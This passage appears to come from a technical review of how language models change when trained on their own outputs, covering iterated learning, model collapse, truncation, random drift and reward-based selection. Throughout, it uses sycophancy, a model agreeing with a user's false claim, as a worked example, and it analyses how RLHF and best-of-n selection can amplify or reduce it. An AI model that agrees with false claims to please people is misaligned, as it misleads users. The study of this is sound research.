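Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, adapted this framework to models that learn from their own outputs. Every generation starts from the same prior, $P_0(h)$, and goes through three phases. In the imitation phase, the new model learns from its predecessor's examples. In the interaction phase, it applies what it has learned to a task and rules out hypotheses that fail. In practice, filtering or ranking the model's outputs plays a similar role. In the transmission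 phase, the model picks the most probable remaining hypothesis and generates examples from it for the next generation.

Their Proposition 1 states that after enough generations the model puts all its probability on one hypothesis,

$$P_{\text{lm}}(h) \to \mathbf{1}(h = h^{\star})$$

where $h^{\star}$ is a stationary point of the prior, such as a local maximum, among the hypotheses that survive the interaction phase. Ren and colleagues see this as useful if the favoured hypothesis is good. They warn that it can also strengthen a harmful bias, or eliminate a second good hypothesis whose prior is only slightly lower than that of the first.

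One of their simulations, which reimplements earlier work on language evolution, shows that the interaction phase can keep the language most favoured by the prior from taking over if that language fails the task. Simulated Bayesian learners named four objects (a circle and a box, each in blue and in red) using four possible names. There are 256 ways to assign the names, and the prior favoured those with short descriptions. The shortest description gives every object the same name, and this useless language took over when learners only imitated each other. When they also had to play a game in which a partner identifies an object from its name, a language with one symbol for colour and another for shape took over instead.

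Ren and colleagues connect the theory to language models through in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They state in Proposition 2 that a model given examples written by an identical model behaves as if it first picked the most probable hypothesis behind the examples and then generated text from it. They argue that as the number of examples grows, the evidence against every other hypothesis becomes overwhelming.

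In this argument, the two types of learner behave nearly identically within a single generation but can differ greatly in the long run. In the example with ten replies, a learner who samples a rule and one who picks the most probable rule choose differently in fewer than one generation in a thousand. Yet their long-run shares are 60% and 92% respectively, because the chain changes rules only in rare generations with ambiguous or misleading data, and the two types differ in those generations.

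Griffiths and Kalish also show that a learner who averages predictions over all hypotheses, weighted by posterior probability, produces the same chain of data as one who samples a hypothesis from the posterior. An ideal Bayesian model that generates text by plain sampling does this averaging, so by their theorem it should reproduce its prior over the generations without exaggerating it. Amplification requires something that moves the model towards its most probable hypothesis, such as a low temperature.

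### How the proof gets from 95% to certainty

In the appendix, Ren and colleagues prove Proposition 1 by treating iterated learning as a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical algorithm that improves an estimate step by step until it reaches a peak. Each learner sees $m$ examples and picks the hypothesis with the best combination of fit and prior. The proof then replaces the average fit on those $m$ examples with its expected value, which is reasonable when $m$ is large. After this replacement, the learner's choice amounts to

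$$h_t = \arg\max_h \left[\frac{1}{m}\log P_0(h) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h_{t-1})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right]$$

where the KL term is the cost of moving away from the predecessor's hypothesis.

This step removes chance from the process. In the example with two replies, A stops at 95% because a model following A occasionally produces two corrections. If the learner sees the expected data instead, that never happens, and a chain that starts at A always stays there. But chance also no longer moves chains from B to A. A learner taught by B would now switch only if A's prior were about 34 times as high as B's, so at 60/40 a chain that starts at B stays there forever.

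Learners can therefore converge fully on a rule other than the favoured one. Griffiths and Kalish note that EM in general can settle on suboptimal hypotheses when the set of hypotheses is discrete. If hypotheses vary continuously, a learner can move uphill in small steps to a nearby peak of the prior. Ren and colleagues' proof for the opposite extreme, one example per generation, relies on a result that gives only a distribution roughly centred on the best hypothesis.

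With continuous hypotheses, though, the theory may predict that a lean persists. Suppose the hypothesis is the model's rate of agreement, and the prior carries as much weight as 100 imaginary replies, 60 of them agreeing. A learner trained on 900 real replies, $k$ of which agree, would pick a rate of $(k+60)/1000$. If the previous model agreed 80% of the time, the next one agrees 78% of the time on average. If the previous model agreed 60% of the time, the average stays at 60%, because the prior peaks there.

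A model that agrees 60% of the time may be unsure whether to follow a rule of agreeing or a rule of correcting, in which case iterated learning can push it towards one of them. Or it may have learned that this rate is normal, in which case choosing the most probable hypothesis preserves it. Measuring the rate once is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The assumption that all learners share a prior fits a reinitialised loop. In a continued loop, each model's posterior becomes the next model's prior, which changes the results of the example with two replies. If learners pick the most probable rule, they become increasingly certain, and about 99% of chains settle on A. If they sample a rule instead, every chain still becomes certain, but 60% settle on A and 40% on B. A slight lean therefore becomes extreme within a single sampling chain, while the average over many chains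 stays the same.

### Experiments with prompted models

Ren and colleagues first tested the theory on older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B). They used a rule-induction task called Abstract Causal REasoning (ACRE), in which some objects turn on a light. The model saw a few combinations of objects and whether the light was on for each, then wrote a rule that labelled every object "on", "off" or "undetermined". It generated new examples from its rule, and a fresh copy of the model inferred a rule from those examples. With five objects there are 243 possible rules, few enough to measure the probability of each.

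When the models only imitated, the entropy over rules dropped almost to zero within a few generations, and faster at lower temperatures. To create a bias, Ren and colleagues renamed one object "screen" and added the sentence "Turn off the screen after the experiment" to the instructions. They tried six versions of this hint, from very weak to very strong. When the true rule had only one object that turned on the light, the probability of "screen: off" approached 100% for five of the six hints. The bias grew less easily when the true rule had four such objects, because more of the examples counted against it.

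They also tested the interaction phase, with eight starting examples that were compatible with "screen: off" but did not require it. The table gives the end-of-chain results for imitation alone and for a version in which an external program checked each proposed rule against the starting examples.

| Model | Starting examples explained, imitation only | With external check | Chains ending in "screen: off", imitation only | With external check |
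|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 4.8 of 8 | 7.7 of 8 | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 (January 2024) | 5.6 of 8 | 7.4 of 8 | 80% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8 | 7.5 of 8 | 90% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.5 of 8 | 6.5 of 8 | 20% | 30% |

Imitation alone made the models lose some of the original evidence, and checking largely repaired this. Checking did not reduce the bias, because a rule with "screen: off" passed the check. Mixtral is an exception, since its 20% is below the one third that a random choice among the three labels would give, so it is hard to count as amplification.

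In a second task, which had no explicit rule, the model invented acronyms in batches of twenty, using its previous batch as examples. Ren and colleagues counted how many were common English words. When 20% to 50% of the initial acronyms were common words, the final share was above 90%. When the initial share was 10%, it rose only to 44%. Passing on only acronyms that were not common words kept the final share between 22% and 50%. Neither task changed the model's weights, so the results show what happens when models learn from prompts, but not whether training has the same effect.

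In a test that involved training, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with DPO. In every round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the best and worst formed a training pair. Responses kept getting longer during training and ended up much longer than those of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Instructing the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length, while helpfulness stayed high. A stricter instruction reduced helpfulness considerably.

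This is weak evidence that a prior bias grows by itself. Language model judges tend to favour long answers, so the judge may have rewarded length in every round. The effect of the new instruction fits that explanation well. The experiment shows that a repeated loop can amplify a bias, but it can't separate the writing model's bias from the ranking model's.

### A fine-tuning test without a judge

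Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) came closer to the theory's conditions in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They ran a reinitialised loop for ten generations with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are also old models. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages for the next, usually at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. They repeated every condition five times. In the main condition, they kept all the text.

The language became steadily more regular. In a set of 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, the share of regular forms Llama 2 produced rose from 62% to 87%. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived until the tenth. German and Turkish showed the same trend.

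Rare constructions lost the most diversity. Guo and colleagues sorted 50 types of sentence construction into quarters by frequency and measured the entropy of each quarter. After ten generations, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its entropy and the most common quarter had kept 88%. Rhetorical questions were among the first to disappear, and simple sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted longest. The number of different words fell by half, from about 28,400 to 14,200.

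The 62% is an average over verbs, most of which have one standard form, so it isn't comparable to the split in the 60/40 example. Surprisingly, regularity rose further at a temperature of 0.5 (to 92%) than at 1.0 (to 81%), even though a lower temperature makes common forms more common and so should protect "went". If other researchers replicate this, it would be good evidence that fine-tuned models have a bias towards regular forms, that repeated training amplifies it, and that sharpening alone can't explain the change.

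One property, compositionality, rose and then fell. Guo and colleagues measured it with a score that is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. In Llama 2 the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Mistral's score changed in nearly the same way. To check whether the early rise came only from the model making irregular human text more regular, they started another chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

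In another condition, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could recover its content, and only the top 70% went into training. Compositionality ended at 0.48 with this filter and at 0.33 when a random 70% was kept, which was about the same as with no filter. This matches the naming simulation, where imitation favoured a language that was easy to learn but useless, and the need to communicate preserved the structure.

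Guo and colleagues say that Ren and colleagues' theory of steadily growing bias does not predict a rise followed by a fall. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because Proposition 1 mainly describes where a chain ends, not how it gets there. A chain can move steadily toward its final state while some measured property rises and then falls, if the intermediate states have more of that property than the first or last. In experiments on sycophancy or other traits, three rounds of growth therefore do not guarantee a higher level after ten.

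### Does a fine-tuned network pick the most probable hypothesis?

The main objection to this account is that fine-tuning isn't Bayesian learning. A network adjusts its weights by gradient descent, often stops before it has fitted the data fully, and never lists hypotheses or compares their probabilities. Ren and colleagues accept that the assumption fails in practice. They reply that all the usual methods raise the probability of the previous model's text, which implicitly favours hypotheses that could have produced it. They cite the growth in response length as confirmation.

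The reply establishes that fine-tuned models learn from their predecessors in a roughly Bayesian direction, but not that they pick the most probable hypothesis, since a learner that samples hypotheses also comes to favour those that explain the data. In the example with two replies, a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis ends at 95% and one that samples stays at 60%, so the prediction depends on which kind of learner a fine-tuned model is. Guo and colleagues list the conditions under which fine-tuning resembles Bayesian sampling as an open problem, although they too cite convergence to the prior and amplification of the prior as if they were the same result.

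Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis, which is a reasonable argument that networks pick the most probable hypothesis. But the hypothesis here is a full setting of the network's weights, and one setting can represent a model that agrees 60% of the time. A network that finds the most probable weights would then behave like the learner who estimates a rate, and its lean would stay the same across generations.

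The theoretical case for amplification is strongest when every round uses the original model again, each round passes on little or ambiguous data, and something in the loop favours the most probable rule over its rivals. A loop that samples from the model without adjusting its probabilities and keeps every output does not meet the third condition, and its expected update to the model is zero. Roe and colleagues' experiments on seven traits directly test whether biases grow in such loops.

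## The case that copying is neutral and sharpening comes from how the loop is run

On a third account, self-training does not by itself favour majority or minority behaviours. A model that trains once on a fair sample of its own text should not change, apart from random error. If it sharpens, the cause is a choice the developer made in sampling or training, such as cutting off unlikely tokens or training on the same responses several times. Ren and colleagues instead expect imitation alone to push a model towards its most probable rule.

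### Why a fair sample gives no push

For each training response, supervised fine-tuning moves the model's weights $\theta$ along the gradient of the response's log-probability, the direction that raises it fastest. If the responses come from the model itself, with exactly the probabilities it gives them, the average of these gradients is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

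The last step works because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. Zhang and colleagues give this derivation, and so do Dipto Sumit, Syeda Fabiayee Jahan and Farig Sadeque in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*.

In the Great Wall example, suppose a single score (the log-odds) controls how often the model agrees with the user. When the model agrees 60% of the time, each agreeing reply in the training data pushes the score up by 0.4 and each correction pushes it down by 0.6. Agreeing replies are more common, but each one has less effect because the model already assigns agreement a higher probability. The average upward and downward pushes, 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6, cancel exactly.

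With selection, the upward and downward pushes on the score no longer cancel. If the model agrees 60% of the time and best-of-2 selection raises agreement in the training set to 84%, the average push is 0.84 × 0.4 − 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the score keeps rising until the model agrees 84% of the time.

Without selection, training starts at the point where the loss is lowest. The average loss on samples from the starting model $\pi_0$ equals the entropy of $\pi_0$ plus the KL divergence of the trained model from $\pi_0$, and the divergence is zero only when the two models are the same. If a few unlucky batches move the model away, more samples from $\pi_0$ pull it back. But the next round's samples come from the model that has already moved, so random errors carry over from one round to the next.

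The derivation covers only the average update, and some optimisers could still favour the majority. An optimiser that ignored the size of each push would push a 60/40 model towards its majority behaviour 60 times for every 40 times it pushed the model away. Sumit and colleagues trained with a version of Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Large pushes from rare responses therefore keep most of their weight, and the tilt towards the majority should be small.

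### Sampling a label or giving the best guess

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) presents an earlier form of the idea, in which a model's predictions end up on the internet and become training data for later models. It considers a hypothetical set of photographs of female health workers, with twice as many nurses as doctors and no visible difference between them. A classifier that always picks the most likely label will label every new photograph "nurse", so the share of nurses grows in the next dataset. A classifier that samples its labels will choose "nurse" two thirds of the time, so the share stays the same.

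They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's outputs stays within some small error $\delta$ of the bias in its training data. If each round adds $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the model, and $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does, then the total amplification is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

however many rounds there are. When the model labels 80% of the new data, this is 5$\delta$. In pure self-distillation $m$ is zero, and the bound no longer limits anything. If each round replaces all the data and shifts the bias by half a percentage point in the same direction, the total shift is 10 points after 20 rounds. Approximate copying is therefore enough to keep a bias stable when fresh human data keeps arriving, but a closed loop has to copy without any consistent error.

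In one of their experiments, Taori and Hashimoto had a model label the people and actions in photographs. They looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the people in the dataset were women, about 70% on average. The first model, trained only on human labels, labelled 90% of the people in these activities as women. After 16 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the figure was 97%. Most of the rise from 70% therefore happened before any feedback and came from the model giving its best guess. In activities with a male majority, the share of people labelled as men rose.

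They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an old language model, to complete sentences, with the model writing 4,000 of the 5,000 new texts in each round. One version used top-p sampling at 0.9, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic texts stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The model produced less toxic text than its training data from the start, and beam search widened the gap.

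Always giving the best guess doesn't amplify every majority. In an image dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to a known tendency of classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. When such a classifier can't tell similar inputs apart, its mistakes tend to reproduce the mix of labels it saw in training.

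### Five rounds with Qwen3-1.7B

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* tests the zero-gradient argument on a more recent language model, Qwen3-1.7B. In the standard version of the loop, the model answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions once each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. Sumit and colleagues then trained it for two passes on all its answers, right or wrong, and used the new model for the next round. They ran five rounds of this continued loop.

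The model became more confident between the first set of training answers and the fifth, with the entropy of its answers falling 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Its accuracy on a separate test of 600 multiple-choice questions barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%. On the 20% of test questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80%.

Sumit and colleagues then varied the loop. The table gives the fraction of entropy the model kept in an average round, and what that leaves after four rounds.

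| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Left after four rounds | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, top-p of 0.95 | 0.795 | 40% | 3 |
| Two passes, no truncation | 0.856 | 54% | 1 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | 0.881 | 60% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p of 0.95 | 0.944 | 79% | 3 |
| One pass, no truncation | 1.003 | 101% | 1 |
| Two answers per question, no truncation | 0.902 | 66% | 3 |
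| Four answers per question, no truncation | 0.919 | 71% | 1 |
| Four answers per question, top-p of 0.95 | 0.856 | 54% | 1 |
| The more confident half of the answers | 0.830 | 47% | 1 |
| Loss that ignores tokens with a probability above 90% | 0.833 | 48% | 3 |
| Loss with a bonus for entropy | 0.858 | 54% | 3 |
| Loss that gives confident tokens less weight | 0.969 | 88% | 3 |
| Reference answers in place of half the model's own | 1.313 | 297% | 3 |

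With one pass and no truncation, entropy was 0.292 nats at the start and 0.296 nats after four rounds. The zero-gradient argument predicts this stability, but the result comes from a single run.

Sumit and colleagues conclude that the second pass causes most of the sharpening and truncation causes the rest. On a logarithmic scale, dropping the second pass removes about three quarters of the entropy loss per round, and turning truncation off removes about a third. (The two effects overlap slightly.)

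A single pass also takes half as many training steps as two passes, so Sumit and colleagues ran a control that trained twice on a random half of the answers. This took as many steps as a single pass over all of them. The control kept 0.881 of the entropy per round, compared with 0.944 for the single pass. By this comparison, about three fifths of the benefit of a single pass comes from training for fewer steps and two fifths from never seeing an answer twice. The number of steps matters more than they suggest in their summary, although by the zero-gradient argument, extra steps on fresh, untruncated answers should do no systematic harm.

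*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) also found that training a reasoning model repeatedly on the same solutions sharpened it much more than training on them once, and left it fragile under further fine-tuning. A comparison model trained without repetition on low-temperature samples did not show the same fragility, so sharpening alone doesn't seem to explain it.

Training that is neutral on the prompts in the loop can still change how the model behaves on other prompts. In the run with no second pass and no truncation, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, but its confidence on the multiple-choice test, which was calibrated at the start, fell to about 7 percentage points below its accuracy.

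### Why repetition makes a model surer

With only one answer to each question, nothing in the data distinguishes an answer the model gives 60% of the time from one it always gives. On the first pass through the data, the answer is a fair sample from the model. By the second pass, the model has moved towards that answer, so the sample is no longer fair, and training on it again moves the model further in the same direction. When a question has several different answers, training on each one counteracts the shift towards the others, which fits the higher entropy that Sumit and colleagues found with two or four answers per question.

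A model can become more certain of each answer without showing the majority behaviour more often. Suppose it agrees with the user 60% of the time on each of 3,000 prompts. One sample per prompt gives about 1,800 agreeing replies and 1,200 corrections. If the model is trained on these replies until it memorises them, it will always agree on the first group of prompts and always correct the user on the second. The entropy on each prompt falls to zero, but the overall rate of agreement stays at about 60%.

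This assumes that the network learns each prompt separately. If it learns a general tendency to agree or correct instead, it learns the average rate across the 3,000 replies, about 60%. Repetition does not favour the majority on average in either case. Sumit and colleagues measured entropy and confidence on factual questions and did not count how often any behaviour occurred, so their results show that the loop made the model more confident, but not that it made majority behaviours more common.

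An experiment by Taori and Hashimoto fits the memorisation example. They deliberately overfitted GPT-2 by training it for five times as many passes, then generated text with beam search as before. The final number of quotation marks per text was 0.8 instead of 5.7, close to the 0.6 for ordinary sampling. The overfitted model gave very high probability to individual continuations, but across many prompts it reproduced the mix in its training data. However, overfitting also raised its perplexity on new text (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 32 to 599.

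### What truncation removes

Truncation favours the model's most likely tokens. With top-p at 0.95, the sampler always picks the most likely token if its probability is at least 95%. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, this happened at 73% of the tokens in the first round's answers and at 90% after five rounds. The sampler preserved 81% of the model's entropy at the start and 64% at the end. The effect compounds because training on truncated text makes the model more confident, so more tokens cross the threshold. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), a study of text generation without training, also observes that truncation turns a nearly certain continuation into a certain one.

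Top-p sampling can remove a behaviour from the training data in a single round. Suppose a model opens with a correction token 4% of the time and an agreeing token 96% of the time. About 120 of 3,000 samples drawn without truncation would be corrections. With a top-p of 0.95 there would be none, because the agreeing token reaches the threshold alone. Zhang and colleagues show that fine-tuning on truncated samples lowers the score of every excluded token at every step, in proportion to its current probability. The probability never reaches zero, but no example in the data pushes it back up. Whether a token is excluded depends on the total probability of the tokens ranked above it, as well as its own probability. The 4% token would have been kept if the tokens ranked above it had added up to less than 95%.

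For the 60/40 model, the outcome depends on how the two behaviours begin. If each has a single opening token, top-p at 0.95 keeps both, and the split doesn't change. But suppose agreement always begins with the same token, at 60%, while corrections begin with forty different tokens at 1% each. Top-p then keeps agreement and 35 of the correction openings, which raises agreement to 63%. If the model learns this distribution exactly and the developer repeats the procedure, agreement reaches 76% after five rounds, 94% after ten and 100% after twelve. With a top-k of 10 instead, agreement rises to 87% in the first round and stays there, because exactly ten openings remain.

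Repeated truncation can also eliminate the majority behaviour, because it favours behaviours that begin in a few predictable ways, whether or not they are more common. For example, if agreement has sixty openings of 1% each and correction has one opening of 40%, truncating at 0.95 each round removes agreement entirely after 21 rounds.

Selecting answers by the model's own confidence also sharpens the model. In one run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of each round's answers in which the model was most confident. The model retained 0.830 of its entropy per round, compared with 0.881 when trained on a random half for the same number of steps. By the end, its confidence on the multiple-choice test had also risen by almost 5 percentage points relative to its accuracy, while training on the random half left this gap practically unchanged. Some sharpening is expected because the most confident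 answers have the lowest entropy, but a single run can't settle the size of the effect.

### Truncation, temperature and better code

Zhang and colleagues' simple self-distillation method for code shows that departures from fair sampling can be useful. One round of training on its own unchecked solutions raised the share of problems Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the temperature of the untrained model gave at most 43.5%.

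Temperature and truncation both contribute to the gain, and temperature can produce a good part of it even when the training samples aren't truncated. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions at a temperature of 2 with no truncation, and about 62% of the outputs were too garbled to contain extractable code. Training on these samples still raised the score to 48.1%. In a separate series of shorter runs, the best setting, a temperature of 2 with a top-k of 10, reached 49.7%, more than any run in that series without truncation. The two figures come from different series, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure what truncation adds.

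The untruncated run also needed truncation when the trained model generated its final answers, because training had made nonsense tokens more likely while evening out the probabilities of useful alternatives. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved by 5.3 percentage points after training on untruncated samples at a temperature of 1.2. But Zhang and colleagues used truncation when testing the trained version and not the original, so some of that improvement may come from the test settings.

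Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, but their proof that successive temperatures multiply lets us calculate what more rounds would do to a 60/40 split between two opening tokens, if each round fitted its samples exactly. They sampled from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.8, which raises probabilities to the power 1.25. Like any temperature below 1, this favours the more likely token, whose share would grow to 62% after one round, 78% after five and 98% after ten. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they used a temperature of 1.6. Temperatures above 1 even out the probabilities, so the larger share would shrink to 56% after one round and be almost exactly 50% after ten.

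Guo and colleagues found growth in regular verbs, but their usual temperature and top-p already favour common forms, so that growth doesn't show that fair copying itself shifts the balance between forms. The smaller growth at a temperature of 1.0 is harder to reconcile with neutral copying, unless truncation or repetition explains it.

### How fast random error accumulates

Even a fair sample rarely matches the model exactly. If a 60/40 model writes 3,000 replies, the share that agree will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. If the next model copies that share exactly and writes another 3,000 replies, a new error adds to the old one. After five rounds, the typical deviation is about 2 points. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that this process is the same as genetic drift, in which the frequency of a gene changes by chance in a finite population.

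For a behaviour with share $p_t$ and a sample of $n$ replies, the expected share in the next round is still $p_t$, and the variance of the change is $p_t(1-p_t)/n$. The quantity $p_t(1-p_t)$, which measures how mixed the model's behaviour is, shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/n$ per round. With 3,000 replies per round, it takes about 2,000 rounds to halve. If each round replaces only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the variance of the change is $\alpha^2$ times as large, so replacing a tenth of the data reduces it to a hundredth.

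In the long run, only one behaviour remains. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that each behaviour's chance of being the one that remains equals its initial share. A model that starts out agreeing 60% of the time and correcting 40% would end up always agreeing in 60% of loops and always correcting in the rest. The average rate of agreement across many loops would stay at 60%.

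Rare behaviours are at risk much sooner. A behaviour with a probability of 0.1% appears three times in 3,000 replies on average, but the chance that it never appears is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. If the model can only repeat what is in its data, the chance that it has lost the behaviour rises to about 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten. By a bound from Suresh and colleagues, a behaviour that starts at 40% has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of disappearing within a hundred rounds.

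Riis notes that a missing form is permanently lost only in models that give zero probability to anything absent from their data. Neural networks don't do this. A network that sees no corrections of one false claim may still see corrections of others, and it keeps much of what it learned in earlier training. After a round with no examples, a behaviour at 0.1% would usually become somewhat rarer but could still appear in the next sample. In a reinitialised loop, the original weights also still contain the behaviour. The figures for disappearance are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast for language models.

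### When the samples are not independent

Drift is this slow only if the 3,000 samples are independent, and a small programming choice can make them dependent. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and divides the token's probability by it. It then chooses the token with the largest result. If a developer sets one random seed for a whole batch, every reply in the batch uses the same random numbers at each position. A token with a probability of 10% that draws the low number 0.05 will be chosen in about 64% of replies.

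If the next round uses the same seed, sampling favours the same tokens again, and training has already made them more likely. Liu and Han ran reinitialised loops with small open-weight models and measured the fraction of four-word sequences in the outputs that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the fraction fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three rounds, and one phrase appeared in every sampled text. With a new seed each round, shared by all replies in that round, the fraction was still 0.95 after three rounds. With a separate seed for each reply, it stayed above 0.99.

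Liu and Han examined the code and data of a peer-reviewed study of repeated training with Gemma-2-27B and found the same kind of seed setting. In one round of the study's released data, three quarters of the texts appeared between 54 and 60 times each. Reused random numbers could therefore have caused some of the rapid collapses that researchers have attributed to self-training. Liu and Han do not estimate how much of that study's results the seed explains.

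Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models became incoherent within three rounds, and their text turned into lists of words, other languages or strings of punctuation. The other five changed slowly. These loops used a top-p of 0.95, penalties for repeated words and a quality filter, so they did not train on exact samples. The failures don't contradict the zero-gradient argument, but they show that a loop can go wrong quickly even when nobody selects for a particular behaviour.

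## The case that the selection rule decides which behaviour grows

A fourth account holds that the score used to select training responses determines whether a behaviour grows or shrinks, while the behaviour's starting share affects how fast it changes. Fair copying favours neither the majority nor the minority behaviour, and selection by likelihood favours particular texts. But a developer can also score responses in other ways, such as with human ratings, and the score can then make a rare behaviour spread or a common one disappear.

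### How a reward changes a behaviour's share

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose exact solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. (They write $\beta$ for the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the penalty weight, so their formulas have $\beta$ where those below have $1/\beta$.) Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Z$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model. The new rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the old rate, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives

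$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{r/\beta})}{Z}$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward across the starting model's responses. The theorem holds for any reward $r$, including a model's own log-probability.

With only two behaviours, the formula becomes simpler. Suppose the model agrees with probability $p$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing responses and its corrections. Then $\mathbb{E}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] = p\,m_1$ and $Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$. Putting these into the numerator and collecting terms gives the change in the rate of agreement:

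$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

As before, a reward of 1 for agreement and a $\beta$ of 1 raise a model's agreement rate from 60% to 80%. The same reward raises a 5% rate to only 12.5% and a 99% rate to 99.6%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for an even split and zero for a model that always behaves the same way, because selection can't favour a behaviour the model never produces. If corrections earn the higher reward instead, the 60% majority drops to 36% in one step.

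When the penalty is strong ($\beta$ is large), $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and only the average rewards of the two behaviours matter:

$$p' - p \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

With an average advantage of 0.5 for agreement and a $\beta$ of 10, the 60% model gains about 1.2 percentage points.

When the penalty is weak, a few exceptional responses can matter more than the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, which the following numbers illustrate. Every agreeing response gets a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 90% get 0 and 10%, which are unusually good explanations, get 5. The average correction therefore gets 0.5, less than agreement. With a $\beta$ of 10, agreement rises from 60% to 61%. With a $\beta$ of 1, each excellent correction gets a weight of $e^5$, or about 148, and agreement falls from 60% to 21%.

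For best-of-n, which depends only on how the responses rank, let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the model's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if none of the other $n-1$ draws beats it, which happens with probability $U(y)^{n-1}$, and the winner can be any of the $n$ draws. Selection therefore multiplies the response's probability by $n\,U(y)^{n-1}$, and the behaviour's share changes by

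$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, U^{\,n-1}\right)$$

In the example with excellent corrections, these make up the top 4% of responses, agreeing responses the next 60%, and ordinary corrections the bottom 36%. Best-of-4 raises agreement from 60% to 83%, because four draws seldom include an excellent correction. Best-of-16 lowers it to 52%, and best-of-50 to 13%. A developer could turn a loop that increases sycophancy into one that reduces it by drawing more samples per prompt, without changing the reward.

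### How raters' preferences become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

so the difference between two rewards is the log-odds of the preference. If raters choose the agreeing response over the correction 55% of the time, the log-odds are $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, and the reward model learns to give agreement an advantage of about 0.2.

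Real pairs differ, so Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias by averaging the log-odds over all pairs with one agreeing response and one correction. They prove that if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward. A small bias among raters therefore creates a reward gap, which raises the rate of agreement.

How often agreement wins does not reliably indicate the gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary responses and −4.6 for the bad ones, and their weighted average is about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction on average.

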